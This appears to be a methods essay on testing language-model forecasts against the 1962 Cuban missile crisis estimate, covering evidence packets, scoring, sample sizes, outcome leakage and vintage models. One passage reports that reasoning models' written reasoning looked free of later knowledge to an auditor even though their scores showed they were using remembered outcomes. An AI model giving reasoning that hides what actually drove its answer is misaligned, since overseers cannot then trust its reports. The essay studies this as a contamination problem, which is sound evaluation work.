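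In *The Perils of Analysis*, a reply to Kent in the CIA's journal, Smith (2007) attacked the weakest point in the analysts' reasoning, their assumption that Moscow understood how angry Americans were about Castro. Nothing in Kent's article suggests that anyone checked this. Their imagined Soviet leader was in effect "a Russian-speaking Western rational actor". Kent speculated that Khrushchev had thought America was going soft. Smith, citing later historical work, says that Khrushchev instead feared an invasion of Cuba and expected that missiles already in working order would prevent one. On that account, the analysts identified his main motive in their first conclusion but drew the wrong inference from it.

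Kent makes a strong point about the evidence, since the best reports did come too late. But a forecaster who accepts his verdict of "unlikely" can still ask how unlikely. Lehman gives two reasons for a higher probability that were available at the time. The build-up was moving much faster than earlier Soviet arms programmes, and only a month before, during Indonesia's dispute with the Dutch over West New Guinea, Moscow had let Soviet crews take submarines on war patrols.

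### Building the information packet

A forecaster being compared with the estimate should have the same information as the analysts who wrote it. The tester therefore includes only documents that had reached those analysts by the end of 18 September, Washington time.

| Document | When analysts had it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate on Cuba's prospects | 1 August | Include |
| Items on Cuba from Kennedy's daily intelligence briefing | 4 August to 18 September | Include, without later commentary |
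| White House statement confirming anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba | 4 September | Include |
| Cable reporting Secretary of State Rusk's view of Soviet aims | 6 September | Include |
| Soviet government statement on Cuba | 11 September | Include |
| CIA summary of recent Soviet deliveries | 11 or 12 September | Include |
| McCone's cables from France | 7 to 16 September | Include in one version, omit from another |
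| Cable describing the draft estimate | 18 September | Omit: gives the human forecast |
| McCone's objection to the estimate | 20 September | Omit: two days late |
| Agent's report of talk about mobile rocket ramps, overheard on 9 September | 20 September | Omit |
| Refugee's sighting of a missile convoy in Havana on 12 September | 21 September | Omit |
| Sighting of a convoy near San Cristóbal on 17 September | 27 September | Omit |
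| Navy photographs of crated bombers at sea, taken in late September | 10 October | Omit |
| All reviews, including Lehman's and Kent's | November 1962 onward | Omit |

The two convoy sightings are the easiest to include by mistake, because they happened within the packet's dates but were reported afterward. Those reports also led analysts to ask for photographs of San Cristóbal, where the U-2 found the missiles.

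Most of the documents are easy to find. The CIA's *Prelude to Crisis* lists 45 items on the build-up, though officials wrote at least four of them after the U-2 had found the missiles. The State Department's *September 1962* lists 18 documents from that month, and JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis September 1962* has the White House statement. But collecting them automatically would be risky, because the State Department's headings reverse the sender and recipient of the cables. *Telegram 19372 to McCone, September 10* is McCone's warning to Washington, and *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18* is Washington's message to him about the draft estimate. A packet that kept these headings would make McCone, the CIA director, appear to doubt his own forecast.

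A tester has to check the dates of documents with the same care. The summary of Soviet deliveries survives as an attachment to McCone's *Soviet MRBMs in Cuba*, a memorandum of 31 October that has to stay out of the packet. The State Department dates the attachment 11 September, but the text says Moscow's statement of 11 September came "yesterday". A day's error makes no difference here, but it would for a document from 18 September. Lehman's review is the most convenient source for the text of Kennedy's daily briefings, but a tester similarly has to copy out only the quoted items and omit every sentence that starts with a phrase like "in retrospect".

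A packet can mislead even if every document in it is genuine and predates the deadline. By the start of 1962, CIA files held 211 reports of missile activity in Cuba, all of them false or mistaken, so an analyst reading a new sighting that September had good reason to doubt it. A tester who uses hindsight to pick the ten most relevant reports hides this record from the model. It is better to draw reports at random or include enough bad ones to show how unreliable they usually were.

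McCone's cables pose a related problem. Leaving them out would deprive the model of his view, which the estimators knew. But four warnings from the head of the CIA in a short packet may lead the model to conclude that the tester put them there for a reason. Running the test with and without the cables shows how much the forecast depends on them.

The tester also has to decide whose knowledge the packet should reproduce. Few CIA analysts working on Cuba had clearance for the U-2 programme, so most did not know that the September flights would avoid the west of the island. The last flight over San Cristóbal had been on 29 August, and according to Lehman, 17 September was the earliest date a camera could have caught missile equipment there. A forecaster who knows about this gap in coverage will give almost no weight to the lack of photographs, while one who does not may find it reassuring.

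### Five questions with rules

An adversary forecast needs a stated action and a deadline. The analysts supplied only the action, so the tester has to choose the deadline. A deadline of 31 December 1962 is reasonable because it leaves enough time for a build-up to develop but is near enough for a forecaster in September to have a view. Most of the questions below come from the estimate's list of possible weapons. The Berlin question is included because Soviet diplomats hinted that September at a confrontation over the city later in the year.

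| Question, asked on 19 September 1962 | Resolution rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will Soviet ballistic missiles with a range of 1,000 km or more be in Cuba on any day up to 31 December? | Presence counts, whenever the missiles arrived and whoever knew | Yes |
| Will Soviet-built jet bombers be in Cuba on any day up to 31 December? | An aircraft counts once it is ashore, even in a crate | Yes |
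| Will the Soviet Union open a submarine base in Cuba by 31 December? | Soviet staff ashore must regularly supply or repair submarines; a port visit does not count | No |
| Will Soviet ground combat units be in Cuba on any day up to 31 December? | Tank, infantry and artillery units count; technicians and air-defence crews do not | Yes |
| Will Soviet or East German forces close the land routes to West Berlin by 31 December? | Closure must stop Western military or civilian traffic for 24 hours | No |

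These rules prevent disputes over scoring. In a memorandum of 29 November 1962, reprinted in *The Aftermath*, CIA analysts estimated that no more than 42 bombers had been delivered, of which 29 were still in unopened crates a few days earlier. Without a rule about crates, one scorer might count 42 bombers and another 13, and if the only early delivery was a single crated bomber, they could disagree about the answer to the question. The range limit in the missile question similarly prevents scorers from counting the air-defence and coastal missiles that Washington already knew about.

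Each rule should also name the source that decides the answer, because sources can disagree. The CIA's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962), written during the crisis, reported "no positive evidence" of nuclear warheads on the island, but Soviet records opened decades later show that warheads were there. For the five questions above, Soviet records should come first, followed by American reconstructions made after the crisis, such as the CIA's (1964) deployment study. Questions about exact numbers are best avoided because the counts differ. Photographs showed 33 medium-range missiles, CIA analysts could account for 36 from the shipping, and Moscow said it had sent 42.

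### How a question can go wrong

Kent distinguished between facts that somebody knows but the analyst does not, such as how many bombers the Soviet air force has, and matters that nobody knows yet because nobody has decided them. On 19 September the analysts treated the missiles as undecided, although Khrushchev had decided to send them months before and the first were already ashore. They had made the same mistake about combat units in their 1 August estimate, when they thought Moscow was unlikely to station any. Soviet armoured groups had arrived by early September.

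When an event is already under way but hidden, a forecaster who correctly expects it can score badly on a question about whether it will begin. Suppose the question had been "Will the Soviet Union begin sending medium-range missiles to Cuba between 19 September and 31 December?" The literal answer is no, because the shipments had begun earlier, so a forecaster who was almost sure that missiles were coming would get a terrible score. Asking whether the missiles will be present in Cuba on any day up to the deadline avoids this problem. The tester should also mark each question as a hidden fact or an open decision and report the scores separately, since a model could be good at inferring what a rival has already done but poor at predicting what the rival has yet to decide.

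The wording can also reveal the answer. "Will the Soviet Union have missiles at San Cristóbal by 14 October?" names a place that no analyst had singled out by 19 September and a date that matters only because of the U-2 flight. "Will Khrushchev withdraw his missiles from Cuba by the end of the year?" reveals that there are missiles. Even a fairly worded question about missiles hints at the answer if it is the only question, so the table also includes a submarine base and Berlin. The submarine base was a real possibility, because Soviet planners had intended to send a submarine force to Cuba and cancelled most of it in late September. A quick check is to show the questions, without the packet, to people who do not know the history and ask them to guess the answers. If they do much better than chance, the questions need rewriting.

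Testers also tend to place their forecasts at moments when something was about to happen. The estimate of 19 September is the obvious moment in this case, because it is famous for being wrong. But in an earlier estimate on the Caribbean, which another State Department note quotes, analysts had called Soviet missile, submarine or air bases there "unlikely for some time to come", and for some months they were right. One solution is a fixed schedule. Suppose a forecaster has to say, on the first day of each month from January to September 1962, whether there will be medium-range missiles in Cuba within 90 days. The answer is no for the first six months and yes for July, August and September. Someone who always answers 0.10 averages 0.277 on the nine questions, and someone who always answers 0.60 averages 0.293. On 19 September alone the second forecaster looks far better, and over the whole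 schedule slightly worse. (The three yes answers all come from the same deployment, so nine questions of this kind carry much less information than nine separate events would.)

### Scoring the forecasts

The analysts gave no probability, so any Brier score for the estimate depends on the one the tester assigns. The values below are illustrative and apply to the missile question, whose answer is yes.

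| Forecaster | Illustrative probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts, 19 September | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Someone who always answers 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| McCone | 0.60 | 0.16 |

The figure for the analysts could reasonably be different. Washington's cable of 18 September described the draft as judging the missiles "unlikely", whereas Kent remembered the wording as "highly unlikely". In his essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, in the CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, Kent proposed that "probably not" should mean about 30 percent and "almost certainly not" about 7 percent. At those values the estimate scores 0.49 or 0.86. McCone scores better either way, but the margin depends on the probability assigned to the wording. A tester should have people who do not know the outcome choose the probabilities, and should publish the scores for the whole plausible range.

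McCone's number is even less certain. He wrote of a "hunch" and called the hidden missiles "quite possible", which a cautious reader might turn into 0.30. That forecast would score 0.49, the same as the most generous reading of the estimate.

The score also clarifies the argument between Kent and his critics. The analysts could have scored better without foreseeing Khrushchev's mistake. Had they taken the pace of the shipments and the Indonesian precedent more seriously and said 0.25, they would still have been telling Kennedy that missiles were unlikely, but their score would have improved from 0.81 to 0.56. The score also penalizes crying wolf, which Kent feared. A forecaster who answered 0.60 whenever a rival received new weapons would score 0.36 on each false alarm.

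The submarine question improves the analysts' average score. They judged a base more likely than the missiles, so the tester has to assign it a probability above 0.10. A probability of 0.15 scores 0.02, which lowers their average for the two questions to 0.42. The estimate contains no judgement on closing the Berlin routes, so the tester has to leave the analysts out of that question instead of guessing for them. Any comparison between a model and a human should use only the questions that both answered.

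### What to compare a model with

A Brier score of 0.20 means little without a comparison, because some sets of questions are much harder than others. The most natural comparison is the historical estimate, which shows what a government of the time had to work with. A model that cannot beat it on the same packet has added nothing. However, someone has to convert the estimate's wording into probabilities, and its analysts had secret material that censors may still be withholding.

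A dissenter's forecast is a tougher standard, but it is easy to abuse. McCone is famous because he was right, and in any large bureaucracy someone will have predicted nearly anything. Smith mentions one scholarly study that found no general lesson in McCone's judgement. McCone's record is also weaker than his reputation suggests, because on 10 August he offered two guesses, missiles and electronic equipment for use against the American launch site at Cape Canaveral. To use dissenters fairly, a tester should choose the office before looking at the outcomes, for example by scoring the CIA director's view in every crisis in the set, including those in which he raised a false alarm.

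The base rate is how often similar events happened in similar cases. In 1962 the obvious count was how often Moscow had stationed ballistic missiles abroad, and as far as the estimators knew, it never had. A count of zero should not become a probability of zero, so the rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which turns k successes in n cases into a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). Lehman compares Cuba with three earlier Soviet arms programmes, in Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia. None included ballistic missiles, so the base rate is 1/5, or 0.20, which scores 0.64. If the tester adds Moscow's six active allies in the Warsaw Pact, the count is zero in nine, the base rate falls to 1/11, or 0.09, and the score worsens to 0.83.

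The comparison group decides whether a simple count beats the estimate, so the tester should choose the group before scoring anything. The count must also use only what people knew at the time of the estimate. Soviet forces stationed nuclear missiles in East Germany for some months in 1959, but historians confirmed this from the archives only decades later. Counting that case would double the base rate to 0.18, using knowledge the estimators did not have.

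Testers can avoid the problem of missing numbers by giving present-day experts the same packet and asking them for probabilities. The experts should have the same questions as the model, a fixed amount of time and no access to anything else. This doesn't work for Cuba, because every Cold War specialist knows what happened, and telling experts to forget it is no more reliable than telling a model to. The method suits obscure crises better. Testers can recruit people who know international politics but not the region or the decade, ask them afterwards whether they recognised the case, and discard the answers of those who did. The remaining answers give a fair picture of what a careful reader can get from the documents, but not of what a country specialist would have concluded from them.

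### How many questions are enough

On the missile question, McCone's illustrative score is 0.65 better than the analysts', but a single question is weak evidence of who was the better forecaster. The usual way to compare two forecasters is to take the difference between their Brier scores on each of many questions and test whether the average difference is statistically distinguishable from zero.

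How many questions this takes depends on the size of the difference worth detecting, d, and on how widely the paired differences vary around their average, measured by their standard deviation, s. A conventional test accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists and aims for an 80% chance of finding one of size d if it does. These choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve, and the number of independent questions needed is

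n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)².

For a difference of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the test needs 7.84 × 25, or about 196 questions. The 0.25 is an assumption, which a pilot study should replace with an estimate. If the true value were 0.35, the test would need about 384. Comparing two forecasters who mostly agree takes fewer questions for the same average difference. In the earlier example of events that happen 80% of the time, answering 0.95 scores worse than answering 0.8 by only 0.0225 on average, but the standard deviation of the difference is just 0.12, so about 223 questions would be enough to detect the overconfidence.

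The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about the same crisis are correlated. A forecaster who guessed that Moscow was building a strategic base in Cuba would have done well on the questions about missiles, bombers and combat units. If each crisis has m questions and the paired differences within a crisis have correlation ρ, the required number of questions grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten questions per crisis and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the test needs about 725 questions from 73 crises.

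| Questions per crisis | Total questions | Crises needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 196 |
| 5 | 431 | 87 |
| 10 | 725 | 73 |
| 30 | 1,901 | 64 |

Writing more questions about the same crises soon stops helping. At this correlation, the tester would need 59 crises even with unlimited questions about each. Asking a model the same question fifty times and averaging the answers makes its forecast steadier but adds no cases.

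Seventy-three crises with good archives on both sides would be very hard to find. A tester can get closer to that number by requiring two-sided records only for questions that need them, such as whether missiles were secretly present, and using crises with thinner records for acts nobody could hide, such as a landing or a border closing. A coarser test is also easier to run, since detecting a difference of 0.10 takes 49 independent questions, or about 181 questions from 19 crises.

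## Checking whether the model already knows the outcome

The training data of every current model covers the Cuban missile crisis. A model can therefore give a probability of 0.99 that Soviet ballistic missiles will be in Cuba by 31 December 1962 without using the information packet, and earn an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0001. Before comparing a model with the analysts of 1962, a tester has to find out whether information about the outcome has reached the model, and how.

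### How the outcome gets in

A model's stated cutoff is only a rough guide to what its training text contains. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites models that gave specific details of events after their stated cutoffs. Companies also update models after the main training, often without disclosing what they added, so outsiders cannot verify the cutoff. This matters a good deal for a test on last year's crisis, but hardly at all for the Cuban missile crisis, which happened some sixty years before the cutoffs of the models now in general use.

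A model that searches the web can find the outcome on a page that was revised but kept its original publication date. Search rankings can also hint at the outcome, because they depend partly on clicks and links, many of which a page gains only after an event has made it interesting. In one case that Kong and colleagues cite, searches limited to documents from before 2020 still returned material that reflected the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They recommend searching archived snapshots that record when each version existed. Digital archives of old documents require similar caution, since the easiest documents to find are often those that later proved important.

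A model can also learn the outcome from hindsight in the packet or in the wording of a question, or because the test uses the wrong date for when the outcome became known. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for testing forecasts on past events, describes a question about the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. The official answer date was 8 June, so the models could search pages dated up to 7 June, but a report naming the three drivers came out that day. GPT-5.3 Codex on one setting found the report and was right in all three attempts. On another setting it did not search and was wrong every time. For a crisis, the relevant date is when the news first reached anyone who might have told the forecaster, which may be well before a government confirmed it.

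Researchers can contaminate a test even when the model has learned nothing about the outcome in training. If they keep rewording the instructions until the simulation matches history, the final wording reflects their own knowledge of the outcome, just as a trading rule adjusted until it would have made money in the 1990s reflects that decade's share prices. They can avoid this by finalizing the instructions before seeing any results, or by adjusting them on one set of crises and reporting scores only on another.

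Few researchers deal with these problems openly, even in finance, where backtesting is routine. Kong and colleagues reviewed 164 papers from 2023 to 2025 on language models in finance, and only 26.8% acknowledged that a model might be using information from after the forecast date.

### Telling a model to forget

If simulated ignorance worked, researchers could test models on events from any period of recorded history. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it with nine models on about 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. (They are a different team from the one that tested models on the 2026 Middle East war.) The questions resolved between 2023 and 2025. Roughly 200 resolved before the earliest training cutoff among the models, so every model had probably read the answers. The rest resolved after the latest cutoff,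 so no model should have known the answers.

Li and colleagues tested four prompts. Each asked the model either to answer directly or to reason step by step first, and either included or left out an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, when none of the answers were known yet. Each model answered each question three times under each prompt, and Li and colleagues averaged the probabilities. They then subtracted the average Brier score on questions whose answers the models could know from the average on questions whose answers they could not. If the instruction made the models answer as if they knew nothing after that date, and the two sets of questions were equally hard, the gap would be zero.

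The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall and 91% for business questions, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, where a gap of 0.111 remained. That is more than twice the difference of 0.05 that a tester might hope to detect between a model and a human analyst, so the model's memory could easily obscure the result. Li and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage strengthens a model's memory of political events. If so, memory of a crisis covered by sixty years of books and films should be even harder to suppress.

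Making the models reason step by step did not solve the problem. Without the cutoff instruction, reasoning improved forecasts of events the models didn't know about and worsened forecasts of events they did, perhaps because a model that answers immediately can repeat the outcome it remembers. With the instruction, reasoning made little difference.

Three of the nine were reasoning models, trained to work through problems at length. They left larger gaps than the other six, 0.086 against 0.064 when answering directly and 0.097 against 0.067 when reasoning first. Their written reasoning nevertheless looked slightly better. Another model, acting as auditor, found no reference to later events in 98.8% of the reasoning models' answers, against 98.2% for the others, and no logical faults in 99.4%, against 96.7%. Human reviewers agreed with the auditor on 94% of a sample of 36. A tester who read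 the transcripts for references to later events would have passed nearly all of them from either group, although the scores show that both groups were using what they knew about the outcomes.

One objection is that the later questions may simply have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues scored the forecasts that Metaculus users had made in the first two weeks of each question. The humans averaged 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, while the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. (The models' gap of 0.13 is larger than any of the gaps above, so it probably describes prompts without the instruction.)

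The human scores do not account for how far ahead the model must forecast. A model that obeyed the instruction perfectly would have to forecast events of 2025 from the start of 2023, two years ahead, but events of 2023 from only months ahead. Obedience alone would therefore produce some gap. The human forecasters did not have this handicap because they were reading the current news.

Comparing two models on the same questions avoids both objections. Questions that resolved in the last three months of 2024 did so after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's.

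| Model | Cutoff | Brier score, late-2024 questions | Brier score, questions after both cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.204 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | About the end of 2024 | 0.136 | 0.23 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 forecast slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions resolved after both models' training cutoffs, but much better on those resolved between the two cutoffs, most likely because its training data included the outcomes. Each model's scores also worsened abruptly at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2. This is the study's strongest evidence that training data included the outcomes, though it rests on two models.

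Li and colleagues' paired examples are less convincing than their scores. In a good one, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. It answered 1.00 and mentioned that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the accession, which it was not supposed to know. But another example presents the Israel–Lebanon ceasefire of November 2024 as beyond the model's knowledge, although the ceasefire came before the January 2025 cutoff they list for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that answered.

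One study recommends testing models only on events after their training cutoffs. Its experiments covered only prompts, so deleting knowledge of the outcomes from a model's parameters might still work.

### Three re-enactments

Several teams have had language models simulate famous wars and crises and measured how closely the results match history. A close match could come from a sound understanding of how states behave, from memory of the events, or from the way the researchers set up the exercise.

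*War and Peace (WarAgent)* (Hua, Fan and colleagues, 2023) had models play the governments in the two world wars and in China's Warring States period. Each model received a profile of its country's forces, economy, grievances and aims, and chose from actions such as proposing an alliance, mobilising or declaring war. The 1914 simulation began with the assassination of the Austrian archduke. With GPT-4 in every role, a world war broke out in all seven runs. On scales where 100 is a perfect match with history, GPT-4 scored 78 for alliances, 92 for mobilisations and 55 for declarations of war. Britain and Germany went to war in only one of the seven runs. Treating that share as a forecast probability of 1/7 would give a Brier score of 0.73.

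Hua and colleagues disguised the countries because they knew the models might have learned the outcome in training. Britain became "Country B", France "Country F" and Alsace-Lorraine "two iron mines". The disguise was thin because the letters were the countries' initials, the United States kept its own name, and Country B was still a small island with large colonies and the world's strongest navy. Most students who had studied the war could recognize it from this description, and GPT-4 presumably could too.

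The researchers then tried to separate memory from reasoning by giving GPT-3.5 extra training on 108 invented exchanges about a 1914 in which Austria-Hungary did not go to war. A world war still broke out in the simulation, which they took as a sign that the result may not depend on what the model had read. This test is weak because GPT-3.5 was not re-enacting 1914 even before the extra training. In its runs, Britain fought France, and the declarations of war scored 8. A model that has learned a false history of Austria-Hungary may also fail to apply it to Country A.

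In another test, the models saw the real names and were told to follow the historical record. All three models then scored 97 on alliances, and their results hardly varied from run to run. With the names disguised, results had differed both between models and between runs of the same model. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4 was not just reciting history when the names were disguised. It can't show that the disguise kept the models from using what they remembered, because the names and the instructions changed together. A run with real names and the ordinary instructions would have separated the two effects, and asking the models which war they thought they were in would have been an even simpler check.

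The models that copied history did worse on declarations of war than the disguised GPT-4, which scored 55, while the undisguised GPT-4 scored 14. They listed wars from the whole conflict, but the scoring covered only its first weeks. A low score therefore does not prove that a model was not trained on the outcome.

The most useful evidence from WarAgent comes from runs in which Hua and colleagues changed the event that starts the simulation. When they told GPT-4 only that the day was sunny and nothing special had happened, every country mobilised but none declared war in three runs. An invented naval clash between Britain and Germany led to war in one of three runs, and an invented Austro-Russian fight over a strait led to war in two of three. A model that was only replaying 1914 would have produced a war every time. Nine runs are few, but they suggest that the events in the prompt affected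 the outcome.

*From Script to Stage* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) re-enacted the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis with a system modelled on film production. A "screenwriter" model turns a user's request into a script with a storyline, "director" models choose among the drafts, and "actor" models play the United States and the Soviet Union. If a director detects that play is leaving the storyline, it injects a "correction event" to bring it back. The simulated crisis ended peacefully but with tense relations, as the real one did.

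That ending is almost no evidence that the models could have forecast it. The original request was "I want to reproduce the Cuban Missile Crisis", and Guo and colleagues kept adjusting it in response to the results. The final version asked for a first run that reconstructed events as accurately as possible. The models also knew the crisis by its real name. Any one of these problems would spoil a backtest, even without a director steering the plot.

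Guo and colleagues' measure of success is also too coarse to show whether a model understood Khrushchev. One program rated the similarity between the actors' decisions and the historical ones at 53.50 out of 100, and GPT-5 mini rated it at 72.50. When they forced Kennedy to take a hard line, American and Soviet forces clashed and the simulation ended in limited war, but the ratings fell only to 50.88 and 66.30. The difference between peace and war was therefore only three to six points. Removing the directors' supervision lowered GPT-5 mini's rating to 51.40, but the directors also review the script before play starts, so we can't tell from the drop how much the correction events contributed.

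The system can still show how changing a leader's temperament alters the story the models produce. This is close to the use Guo and colleagues intend, since they describe the system as an aid to research and "not a predictive engine".

In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (Jansen and Pehlke, 2025), models playing each side proposed one to three actions at every turn, producing a tree of possible crises up to four moves deep. A neutral model then assigned each side a payoff for every ending. An ordinary program worked backward from the endings, choosing the best option for whichever side had the move, to find the path two rational players would follow. Of 60 runs, 56 (93%) ended in de-escalation.

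The runs often reached that ending by the wrong steps. Jansen and Pehlke compared each run with a four-step summary of the real crisis, in which the United States imposes a blockade, Moscow objects in public while offering talks in private, the two sides exchange assurances, and the missiles leave. In the 43 runs with four moves, the first step matched the summary in 54%, the second in 44%, the third in 35%, and the last in all of them. A model reciting the crisis would probably have got the blockade right more often. But the exercise did not check whether the model remembered the crisis, and a model can remember how a crisis ended without reproducing the steps that led there.

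The language model may predict de-escalation in the Cuban crisis without remembering the outcome. If the neutral model gives nuclear war a terrible payoff, working backward will predict de-escalation in almost any nuclear crisis. Running the same procedure on crises in which the rival did fight, such as Korea in 1950 or Kuwait in 1990, would test this. If 93% of those runs also ended in de-escalation, the Cuban figure would show only that the method tends to predict peace.

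### Quizzing the model

The easiest check is to ask the model, in a fresh session without the packet, what happened in the crisis, who made the decisions and how it ended. Correct and detailed answers rule the case out as a forecasting test for that model. Wrong answers are much weaker evidence that the model doesn't know the outcome, because the models in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* rarely mentioned later events but still benefited from knowing them.

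A more sensitive test is to give the model the forecast questions with an empty packet. Someone who knew only how rarely Moscow had stationed missiles abroad would put the probability of missiles in Cuba at perhaps 0.1 or 0.2, so an answer of 0.9 indicates that the model is recalling the outcome. Less extreme answers are harder to interpret, because models can beat chance on general knowledge alone. Ma and colleagues gave four models 300 multiple-choice questions about events after the models' training cutoffs and did not let them search. The models scored 41 to 45 out of 100, where random guessing would have scored 34. A tester therefore also needs some questions whose answers the model cannot have learned, to measure how well it does with an empty packet on general knowledge alone.

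The quiz adds little for the Cuban missile crisis, because the model obviously knows how it ended. It is more useful for lesser-known crises, such as the West New Guinea dispute of 1962, which a model may have read only a few pages about.

### Comparing scores on either side of the cutoff

A tester can also repeat Li and colleagues' comparison using crisis questions from before and after the model's cutoff. Much better scores on the earlier questions suggest contamination if human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard.

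This comparison takes many questions. Because the two sets contain different events, the tester cannot pair the scores, and the number needed on each side is twice (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)², where s is now the standard deviation of the individual scores and d is the gap the tester wants to detect. Assuming s is 0.25, detecting a gap of 0.111 takes about 80 questions on each side, and a gap of 0.07 takes about 200. The result is an average, so the tester cannot use it to tell whether memory helped with a particular crisis. Subtracting the average gap from a model's score on Cuba would not correct that score, because models know Cuba far better than most events.

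Crises of the 1960s all predate the training cutoffs of current models, so a tester can't compare accuracy before and after the cutoff without using vintage models, which are trained only on older text. As a rough substitute, the tester can compare famous crises with obscure ones from the same decades. If a model's advantage over human readers of the same packets grows with the fame of the crisis, memory is the likely reason. Famous crises also tend to be harder to predict, though, because people remember the ones that surprised everyone.

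### Masking names and dates

Replacing names and shifting dates, as *SocietyBench* does, can work when many events look alike, such as monthly trade figures or local elections. Cuba is a bad candidate because most models would probably recognise the crisis from one sentence saying that Country S is shipping arms to an island whose government defeated an invasion backed by its neighbour, Country U, the year before. Removing the invasion, the island and the distance from Country U would make recognition harder, but the estimators relied on those facts to judge what Moscow wanted and what it would risk.

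A lower score after masking is also ambiguous, because masking may have stopped the model from recalling the outcome or removed information that analysts properly had in 1962, such as how Khrushchev had behaved over Berlin. Asking the model afterwards to identify the crisis helps a little. If it names Cuba, the tester should discard the forecast, as they would for a human expert who recognised the case. If it doesn't, it may still know the outcome, as it may after failing a quiz.

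Altering the evidence, as Hua and colleagues did with their invented starting events, is more informative. A tester could give the model one packet with the real documents and another in which the arms shipments stop in August. If the model puts the probability of missiles at 0.9 in both cases, its forecast does not come from the packet. The test shows whether the model responds to evidence, but a model that responds may still be starting from a remembered answer.

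### Auditing what the model retrieves

*OracleProto* is the most thorough attempt to control what a model finds when it searches. The system blocks results dated after the forecast, and a second model then reads the remaining results and discards any that mention, or might mention, anything later. This second model isn't given the question or the answer, so it can't favour evidence that supports the correct answer.

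Ma and colleagues had the same four models search with and without the second model's filter. The models scored 72 to 73 with date limits alone and 56 to 61 with the filter added. This drop of 13 to 16 points was larger than the 11-point gap between the best and worst of 27 models and settings in the main test, so the choice of filter could matter more than the choice of model. Leaks do not explain the whole drop, because the filter kept only about two-fifths of the results and also removed permitted material, such as schedules and speculation about future events. In one case it removed a page from September 2025 because it wrongly treated that date as later than April 2026.

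Ma and colleagues then had another model audit 10,000 results that had passed the filter. It flagged 137, or 1.37%, as stating facts from after the forecast date. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the results it had cleared. Finding none in 1,000 is still compatible with a leak rate of up to about 0.3%, or some 30 more leaks in the sample. The risk is higher for a forecast than for a single result, because a model that reads eight filtered results, about what four searches would leave, has roughly a 10% chance of seeing at least one leak if leaks are distributed randomly.

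The same procedure would work for an archive. Someone who does not know the forecast questions could read every document in the Cuban packet and mark any passage that refers to a later event, such as a stray page from a 1963 review. A second reader could then check a sample of the documents the first had passed. But this audit would cover only what the model is given to read, not what it has already learned. To address the latter, Ma and colleagues apply a rule before any search, admitting a question only if the model's cutoff comes before the forecast date. Under that rule, only a vintage model could be tested on the Cuban crisis.

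## Testing models that cannot know the outcome

Researchers have built several vintage models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen date, and one team has tested current models on a war that began after their training ended. Either approach should give testers a model with no information about the outcome, but in practice later information reached the models in both cases.

### Keeping later text out of a vintage model

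The vintage models best suited to twentieth-century crises are Talkie, Ranke-4B and TypewriterLM, the model presented in *A Language Model from 1913*. In the table, a token is a word or a fragment of one.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens, mainly English | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English | 1913 |
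| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 |

Ranke-4B is a family of models, one for each cutoff. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain that its builders trained the models from scratch because no prompt can fully remove a modern model's hindsight. The paper compares a modern model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the Second World War.

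Leaving out everything published after a cutoff does not reliably enforce it, because library catalogues are often wrong about dates. TypewriterLM was supposed to have a 1913 cutoff, yet it gave 1918 as the founding year of Czechoslovakia, and an earlier version described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Its builders traced these answers to two series, a survey of American minerals that began in 1882 and a congressional journal that began in 1789, because the filter had dated every volume by the year its series started.

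Keeping modern text out of the training data was also difficult in other languages. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained models on Polish text up to 1918 and found 13 modern editions among the scans, none of which had been caught using the catalogue's date field. Searching for modern words helps but produces false alarms. "Stalin" was a surname in the Polish press of 1914, and an encyclopedia seemed to mention 1989 because the transcription software had misread 1289. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, first dated Chinese books by the dynasty named in their opening lines. That rule placed Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty.

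DGoettlich, who works on Ranke-4B, explained on the forum Hacker News (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025) that the team drops documents whose date is uncertain in the source. If a document has several possible dates, the team uses the latest. During training, the team also checks that the model learns facts from before the cutoff but not from after it.

Talkie's builders trained a program to detect phrases that are out of place in old text and used it to filter documents, but it missed some. According to *Introducing talkie*, a smaller early version could list Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal laws, and the current one retains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The builders also avoided modern AI transcription because it inserted modern facts into old pages. Conventional software doesn't do this, but it garbles the text so badly that training on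 its output was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions. Simple clean-up rules raised that to 70%.

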